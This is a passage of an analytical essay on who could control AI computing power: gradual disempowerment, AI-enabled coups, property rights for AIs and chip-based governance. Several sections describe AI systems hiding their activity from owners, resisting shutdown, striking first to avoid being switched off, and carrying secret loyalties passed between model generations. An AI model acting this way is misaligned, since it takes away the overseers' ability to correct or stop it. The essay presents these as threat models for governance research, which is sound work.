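They do suggest how dependence can weaken control even if the off switch still works. Suppose stopping a system costs *c* a day for *d* days, and there is a probability *p* that leaving it on will cause harm worth *H*. On a simple comparison of expected costs, stopping it is worthwhile only if

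*p* > *cd*/*H*

If stopping an AI system costs $100 million a day for ten days and the harm it might cause is $50 billion, the owner should stop it when the chance of harm is above 2%. If customers come to rely on the system so heavily that stopping it costs ten times as much, the threshold rises to 20%, as long as the possible harm stays the same. The owner then needs much stronger evidence before acting, which an AI can withhold by hiding what it is doing.

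The company and the public may also disagree about whether to stop the company's system, because the company pays most of the cost of stopping it, while other people may suffer most of the harm if it keeps running.

### Losing control by degrees

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this kind of dependence could spread through society until people had lost most of their influence. Companies and governments would keep handing over tasks because AI did them better or more cheaply, and this could happen without any AI plotting against people.

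*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a slow loss of control in which small disruptions weaken society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control gradually without such an event. They think institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because institutions can't function without human work. If AI removed the need for that work, much of the pressure on institutions to serve people would disappear.

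The economy is a clear example. People can buy coffee because they earn money from their work, and because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money too. Wages have made up about 60% of American output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI did most of the work, fewer people would have wages to spend, and companies would have less reason to make what people want.

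Losing control of computing infrastructure might look like success at first. In simulations that Kulveit and colleagues draw on, wages rise as AI begins to take over tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. People could stay rich while making a smaller share of economic decisions, and most of the economy's resources could go into computing infrastructure for purposes they had not chosen. In a worse outcome, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy, leaving them unable to afford necessities.

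Culture depends on people to spread ideas, so an idea that ruins the communities that hold it tends to die out with them. AI systems that wrote, selected and passed on ideas could keep such an idea alive without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues cite an early, mostly harmless case. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody character called Sydney, users posted their conversations with it, and later models learned from those posts. Models from other companies could then imitate Sydney with very little prompting.

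AI companions may weaken control more directly. If millions of people come to see an AI as a friend or partner, any government that wants to switch it off will face opposition from its own voters.

States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator has to worry that the army will refuse an order. A state that taxed AI companies and used AI for its administration and police could safely ignore its citizens, and could detect protests before they grew. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state with those that live off oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens.

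The evidence on whether oil weakens democracy is mixed. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, using data covering many decades, found that greater dependence on oil did not generally make countries less democratic. Institutions may therefore survive a change in the source of government revenue. But oil states still need people to run their offices and armies, and in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario AI takes over that work as well.

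Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to doubt that these systems would keep one another in check. Those with influence over one system can use it to gain influence over another, as when tobacco companies used their profits to shape laws and public attitudes. Trying to repair one system can also put more strain on another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for example, people could still buy what they needed, but they would depend on a state that no longer needed them. Companies, governments and individuals also face similar incentives to hand work to AI, so all the systems could weaken together.

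### Would people let it happen?

Many people would presumably resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that scenarios of gradual loss of control include plenty of feedback that speeds up the decline but none that slows it. In these scenarios society meets disaster without serious opposition, although in the past people have argued over new technologies, organised against them and changed their course. He uses the term "social singularity" for a major upheaval that the mere expectation of powerful AI could cause before the technology arrives, much as a rumour can start a run on a healthy bank.

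Jedlička is right that the forecast should include resistance, such as the training pauses and cancelled data-centre projects of 2026. But he is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do consider opposition and explain why it might fail. Limiting AI means giving up some of its benefits, so companies have a reason to get around the limits. A country that accepts the limits may also fall behind one that doesn't. And some of the social forces Jedlička describes, such as attachment to AI and the growing difficulty of reversing past choices, could speed up the handover.

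Strikes and votes give people influence only as long as employers need workers and officials carry out what elected governments decide. People have a good chance of slowing or redirecting the change if they resist before this influence fades, but they may have little bargaining power left if they wait until most people feel worse off.

Another objection is that AI systems that served people would warn them and act for them. Kulveit and colleagues partly agree, and propose, among other things, giving people AI delegates that represent their interests. But when many companies' AI systems faithfully follow instructions to cut costs, the combined effect can harm everyone. A citizen's delegate would also have to compete with the AI of large organisations, which can afford far more computing power.

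The scenario is still mostly a forecast. Firms report that AI has had little effect on employment so far, and nobody has shown that it has made governments less attentive to their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues suggest ways to check, such as measuring how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. Without regular measurements like these, it is hard to distinguish useful help from a gradual loss of human influence.

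### Owning machines without controlling them

Owners could lose control of a data centre even though an AI can't take legal title to it. Title gives them only a right to decide how it is used. To use that right, they need to understand their choices and have someone who will carry out their orders.

A company could lose control of its data centre while still owning every chip and collecting the rent. This could happen if it left an AI to run the site, no longer employed engineers who could take over, and owed its customers heavy penalties for any interruption. Its directors would read reports written by the AI and choose among options it had prepared, but they could not check the reports, run the site themselves or afford to close it.

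Shareholders have long been in a milder version of this position. In 1932 the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means described how ownership of large American companies had become separate from control, because thousands of small shareholders left decisions to professional managers. Shareholders can still replace bad managers, since other people know how to do the job. If only AI could run a data centre, its owners might replace one AI with another, but they couldn't easily go back to people.

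Wealth may not protect owners for long either. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocrats held most of the country's wealth at the start of the industrial revolution and still lost power to industrial entrepreneurs. The aristocrats kept much of their land, but the new wealth and influence came from industry. Owners of today's chips could likewise keep their property while AI systems directed the building of much larger data centres. Unlike land, chips also wear out and lose value within years, so owners would have to keep reinvesting to maintain their position.

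Property rights also depend on courts and police. If courts and police relied on the same AI systems that controlled a data centre, an owner trying to reclaim it would depend on those systems to enforce an order against themselves.

An owner can test how much control remains by having staff run the data centre for a day without the AI. If they can, they would have time to investigate a suspected problem before turning the AI back on. Regular drills would also maintain skills that staff would otherwise lose by leaving the work to the AI. But each drill costs money and risks an interruption, so a company competing on price has a reason to skip it, especially after years without a problem.

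## Who could hold computing power after AI surpasses people

If a company's staff can run its data centre for a day without AI, the company still has some control over it. That test will get harder to pass as AI improves, because fewer people will be able to do the work or judge whether a machine has done it properly. Companies are only one possible holder of computing power after AI surpasses people, and any other holder would also have to control machines it couldn't fully check.

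| Holder | How it could come to hold compute | What its control would depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | They buy or rent chips, as they do now | Managers, auditors or other AI systems that can check the work |
| A state | It regulates, closes or takes over data centres on its territory | Officials who understand the machines, and police and soldiers who obey the law |
| A small group | Its members lead a company or government and make the AI obey them alone | The AI's continued loyalty |
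| The public | It gets public data centres, personal allowances or a share of profits | A body that can stop the machines on the public's behalf |
| AI systems | People give them property rights, or they take control without any | Other AI systems, and whatever they still need from people |

### Companies

Shareholders elect a board, which can appoint managers, approve spending and sell assets. These powers work only if people carry out the board's decisions. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. The board couldn't run OpenAI without them, and Altman returned within five days.

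If AI did most of the work, a board could ignore such a threat. But it would also lose a good source of independent information, since employees notice mistakes, argue with managers and sometimes talk to journalists. Directors would need someone else to check the AI's work. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. They promised internal controls on their models, a team to make sure the controls work, and outside audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that in December they agreed to hire an auditor by the end of 2026 and to aim for an independent board committee to review compliance by the end of January 2027.

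An auditor that relied on the company's own AI could miss whatever the board had missed. Another developer's AI might catch it, which is one reason Evans and colleagues want rival institutions to check one another's systems.

A board may also know about a danger but be unable to afford a response. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, a Common Dreams opinion piece that draws on Reuters' account of Anthropic's draft prospectus, says the company has committed $518 billion or more to computing infrastructure over ten years. Anthropic can't cancel about 80% of that, so it owes more than $400 billion whether or not it uses the chips. The company also told investors that its models could "resist shutdown".

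Anthropic has shown that it can still delay some of its work. On 30 November 2026, 11 days after its shares began trading, it announced that it would put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security. Smaller experiments continued, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports OpenAI's argument that competition keeps power from gathering in a single organisation. Competition limits what a company can do to its customers, but it also puts cautious companies at a disadvantage. OpenAI has itself cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common safety standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

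Those standards would limit how far AI may surpass people, and developers would raise the limits as safeguards improved. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, accept that even a system that shares human intentions could escape control if its abilities went far beyond human understanding. They would measure ability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

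Each *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower perplexity. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories can't easily compare their figures and that the measure doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stay within the limit while its AI became much more capable. OpenAI also didn't specify who would enforce the limit.

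### States

A government can control computing power without owning any, through its laws and its control of borders. The United States, for example, restricts sales of advanced chips to China. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked Congress to tighten the controls by passing the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. Export controls affect how much computing power each country has, but they don't help a government control the AI that runs in its own country.

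The European Union has gone further in regulating the models. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand safety measures, restrict a model's availability or require its withdrawal from the market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But these powers cover only the European market, so a developer could withdraw a model from Europe and keep using it for research in an American data centre.

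Most of the chips are in the United States, where federal policy still relies on voluntary promises such as the White House accord. President Trump has also created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate policy. Its charter reportedly includes the question of whether AI laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). The force's report is due in early 2027.

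Amodei wants a law that would let the government block unsafe models and put independent evaluators inside AI companies. The law might also make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. He opposes a full pause because he thinks authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Representative Greg Casar replied that Congress should ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

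Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have introduced bills to do this. The bills would also suspend work on systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until a federal review process was running (Landes, 2026, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*). A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 30% of its 16-bit speed would reach that threshold in about 39 days. Training DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, took about 3 × 10^24 operations, so developers can already build quite capable models below the threshold, and better algorithms will make this easier every year.

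Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and Sanders plans to revive the legislation in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. If Congress passed it, Trump could veto it, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

A state could also become an owner. In June 2026 Sanders proposed that the federal government take a 50% stake in AI companies. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that the government would have a reason never to let the companies fail. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) mocks Trump's supporters for also backing federal stakes after years of attacking socialism. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass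 destruction that oligarchs should not control. Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), answers that every major information technology has brought similar demands for central management.

Public ownership would give voters some influence over who runs the machines. It wouldn't make officials any better than company directors at checking what those machines do, and a regulator may be less willing to close a business that earns the government money. Public ownership would also put the most capable AI under the same leaders who command the army.

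### A small group

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could free a would-be ruler from depending on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. The paper considers systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and describes three ways they could help a few people seize a country.

AI could replace the people whose cooperation a ruler needs. If robots and drones did the work of soldiers and obeyed only the head of state, a coup would need far fewer human supporters.

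Another is to build hidden loyalties into AI systems. A chief executive could order an AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him, and that generation could do the same to its successor. The models would behave normally until they had a chance to act. Researchers have already trained small-scale "sleeper agents" that hide their aims like this. If an independent audit had a 20% chance of finding the loyalty in each generation, the chance of finding it within five generations would be 67%. But the chance would be much lower if the auditors depended on AI that shared the loyalty.

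A group could also get exclusive access to the best AI. A laboratory that used its models to do its research might pull far ahead of its rivals, and its leaders could cite security as a reason to keep the newest models to themselves. They could then use millions of copies of these models to plan a takeover, design weapons or break into military systems.

*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) distinguishes three ways the group might use these advantages: a military coup, a private group building its own armed force, and elected leaders using AI to dismantle checks on their power. The group wouldn't have to own many chips, since company leaders or government officials can direct machines that belong to someone else.

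Davidson and colleagues want developers to forbid their models to help with coups, audit them for hidden loyalties and protect the training process from insiders. They also want developers to disclose what their models can do and give several independent parties access to them. They say governments should buy military AI from more than one supplier, make sure no one person can command enough of it to stage a coup, and avoid gathering all frontier AI development in one project unless they have to. The last recommendation is a good argument against some forms of nationalisation.

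Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader might remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power. One LessWrong reader pointed out that a leader who fears a coup may install allies at the laboratories, and another feared hackers as much as insiders.

A third reader questioned the priority of the work. Suppose an AI takeover would destroy all the value of the future, a human takeover would destroy only a tenth of it, and a human takeover would prevent an AI one. If the chance of an AI takeover is otherwise *p*, stopping the human takeover saves a tenth of the future's value but creates an expected loss of a fraction *p* of that value. Stopping the human takeover is then worthwhile only if *p* is below 10%.

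One answer in the same discussion was that an attempted coup makes an AI takeover easier. The plotters have to trust the AI with power, and they can't easily get other people to monitor it because most people would oppose them. Many safeguards, such as audits and better security, reduce the risk of both a coup and an AI takeover. That seems reason enough to adopt them, whichever takeover would be worse.

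### The public

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation water for generations without ruining them. In the Swiss village of Törbel, for example, a 1517 rule forbade anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. She found eight conditions that long-lasting arrangements tended to meet.

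| Ostrom's condition | Does today's AI compute meet it? |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on the resource and who may use it | Yes. Operators can count chips and close accounts |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Partly. Companies adjust prices and limits to demand, but for their own commercial reasons |
| Users help make the rules | No, except in some public and university centres |
| Monitors answer to the users | No. Operators measure use closely, but they answer to the owners |
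| Penalties increase with the offence | Partly. Companies can warn, restrict or ban a user |
| Users can settle disputes cheaply | Rarely. A company usually judges complaints about itself |
| Governments let users organise themselves | Mostly. People may form computing cooperatives, but these own few chips |
| Small bodies work within larger ones | Partly. Some universities share national machines in this way |

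Compute mostly meets the conditions that make a resource manageable but fails those that give its users a say. Fishermen often have to share the sea because nobody can fence it, but the owner of a data centre can easily keep people out, so a society would have to choose to share its data centres.

Some governments have made that choice on a small scale. A 2025 California law set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public cloud for research and other uses in the public interest. The group's report is due by January 2027, and the programme depends on funding from the legislature. By late 2025, the European Union had selected 19 "AI factories", where start-ups, smaller companies and researchers can apply for time on public supercomputers. Both projects could widen access, but publicly owned machines still make up a tiny share of the world's AI compute.

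In a 2024 interview, Altman proposed "universal basic compute" as a possible alternative to a universal basic income. Each person would get a share of a future model's computing power, which they could use, sell or donate to something like cancer research. TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course correct* reports that in 2026 he contrasted a future controlled by "a small handful of companies" with one in which people hold power in a decentralised way. OpenAI's stated principles include putting AI systems with substantial computing power in everyone's hands, according to Developments Today's *OpenAI frames AGI as a political and economic question*.

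If everyone on Earth had an equal share of the 20 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025, each person would get about three and a half minutes on an H100 a day, worth about $43 a year at $2 an hour. If the world's stock kept growing by a factor of 2.6 a year, after five years the daily share would be about seven hours, though an hour would probably sell for much less. People who needed money would tend to sell their shares, possibly to the companies that hold most of the compute now. A government could prevent this by making the shares impossible to sell, as it does with votes, but they would then be less useful to people with nothing to run.

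Another approach is to share the profits and leave the machines with their owners. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", in which AI companies promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large future profits. Suppose a company promised half of its yearly profits above $1.2 trillion, which is about 1% of the world's annual economic output. If it later made $2 trillion in a year, it would owe $400 billion, or about $50 for every person alive. Companies may expect such a promise to cost them little while huge profits seem unlikely, but somebody would have to enforce it against a company that had become extremely powerful.

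Neither an allowance nor a dividend includes a right to stop the machines. A person with an hour of computing time could choose how to use it, but couldn't prevent the owner from using the rest of the data centre to design weapons. Giving every individual a right to stop the machines wouldn't work, because no hospital could rely on a data centre that any of a billion people might switch off. People can hold this right only together, through a court, regulator or elected government that can order a shutdown and has the staff to carry it out. The European Commission's power to withdraw models is a limited version of this right.

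A country could have either a strong right to stop AI or free compute for everyone without having the other. The right to stop AI is the better protection against losing control. Universal compute could even weaken that protection, because voters who depended on their compute allowances would have a reason to oppose a shutdown.

### AI systems as owners

The law doesn't recognise AI systems as owners, and Idaho and Utah have passed statutes that deny them legal personhood. However, the legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that a person could set up an American limited liability company, bind it by contract to follow a program's decisions and then withdraw, leaving the company with no members. The program would in effect control whatever the company owned. Courts would probably reject this arrangement, in which case they could close the company.

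Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argued in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that people should openly give some AI systems property rights for the sake of peace. They consider AIs with their own goals and enough power to be dangerous. People can switch off or retrain such an AI at any time, so it has a reason to attack first. People who expect an attack have a reason to switch the AI off sooner. Both sides would prefer peace, but each does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

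Salib and Goldstein would let these AIs own property, make contracts and sue for damages. They would then have something to lose from a conflict, and both sides could gain from trade. Suppose an AI gains *t* from trade each year and values each year's gain at a fraction δ of the one before. Permanent peace is then worth

t + δt + δ²t + … = t/(1 − δ)

If *t* is 10 and δ is 0.9, peace is worth 100 to the AI, so it would not attack for an expected gain of 60. But if it learned to make half of what it now buys and *t* fell to 5, peace would be worth only 50, and the AI would gain more by attacking. The argument is therefore strongest while AIs still need a lot from people, or while an attack would probably fail.

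Property rights would also let AIs buy chips. If AIs owned 1% of the world's compute and their holdings grew by half each year relative to everyone else's, they would own most of it in the twelfth year without breaking any law. Some technology leaders oppose such a transfer of power. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

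In a 2009 post, *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson argued that people should care more about sharing a system of law with robots than about robots sharing their values. Retired people own a great deal and produce little, but younger, stronger people don't kill them for their savings, partly because that would undermine the laws that protect everyone else. If AIs relied on the same property law to keep peace among themselves, they would have a similar reason to respect what people own. People could then live well on a shrinking share of a much larger economy.

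But retired people can vote, and most workers expect to retire one day. An AI would never expect to become human, so AIs could agree to take property only from humans without making their own less secure. They might be able to do this legally. Between 1946 and 1950, under American occupation, Japan's government made absentee landlords sell all their tenanted farmland. Inflation soon made the payments almost worthless, and the country's other property laws stayed in place. Human owners who didn't produce anything or help enforce the law would have little to bargain with if AIs wanted to change it.

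Hanson is probably right that shared law would help for a time, particularly if the AIs were numerous, had competing interests and did business with people under the same contracts. Shared law would be a much weaker protection once AI systems also ran the courts and police.

### Why chips are easier to govern than software

All of these arrangements need some way to enforce their rules. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that chips are an unusually good means of enforcement. Large clusters can be detected because they need big buildings and a lot of electricity. A seller or government can withhold chips from someone, officials can count them, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones.

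Software has almost none of these features. A copy of DeepSeek-R1 fits on an ordinary disk, and a government can't easily count such copies or get them back. The government may have a much better chance of finding the thousands of chips needed to run many copies at once.

Sastry and colleagues describe three uses for this advantage. Governments could require reports on large clusters to learn who is developing powerful AI, direct chips toward beneficial research, or enforce rules by denying chips to violators. The advantage is greatest for large training runs, and it may shrink as algorithms improve and smaller clusters can do the same work.

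Engineers could also build some checks into the chips themselves. A chip can hold a secret key and use it to sign a reply to a trusted server. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that takes *t* milliseconds must come from a chip within

300*t*/2 = 150*t* kilometres

of the server. A ten-millisecond reply puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. A smuggler can delay the signal and make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer without stealing the key. In December 2025 Nvidia said that it had built optional software to help customers track the location of their chips. The Chip Security Act would make location checks compulsory for advanced chips that American companies export.

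Recent Nvidia chips can also prove that they are genuine and are running approved low-level software. This doesn't reveal what a model is for, since training a model for medicine can look much like training one for hacking. Researchers have proposed chips that record how much training they do, or that stop working without a regularly renewed licence. As of 2026 these are mostly designs and prototypes, and engineers would have to make them resist tampering by owners who can open the chip.

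The same tools would give enormous power to whoever controlled them. A government that could disable every unlicensed chip could shut down its opponents' computers or those of an allied country, and an AI or hacker that stole the licensing key could do the same. Nvidia argued in 2025 that chips should have no "kill switches", partly because these would give attackers a target. Sastry and colleagues warn that controls on compute could threaten privacy and concentrate power. They recommend limiting the controls to large AI clusters and exempting personal computers.

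One remedy is to divide the key among, for example, five independent bodies, any three of which can act together. If each body has a 10% chance of falling under an attacker's control, the attacker has about a 0.9% chance of getting three or more parts, compared with 10% for a single key. Requiring all five parts would reduce the attacker's chance to one in 100,000. But if each body also had a 10% chance of being unable to respond in an emergency, the group would fail to act 41% of the time. Countries might therefore require many approvals to start a very large training run and fewer to stop one.

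Dividing control over the machines would help as well. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries. It also argues that agreements to share power may be possible only before an intelligence explosion. A company or country that doesn't yet know whether it will win has a reason to want protection against the winner, but once it has won, it would have little reason to sign such an agreement.
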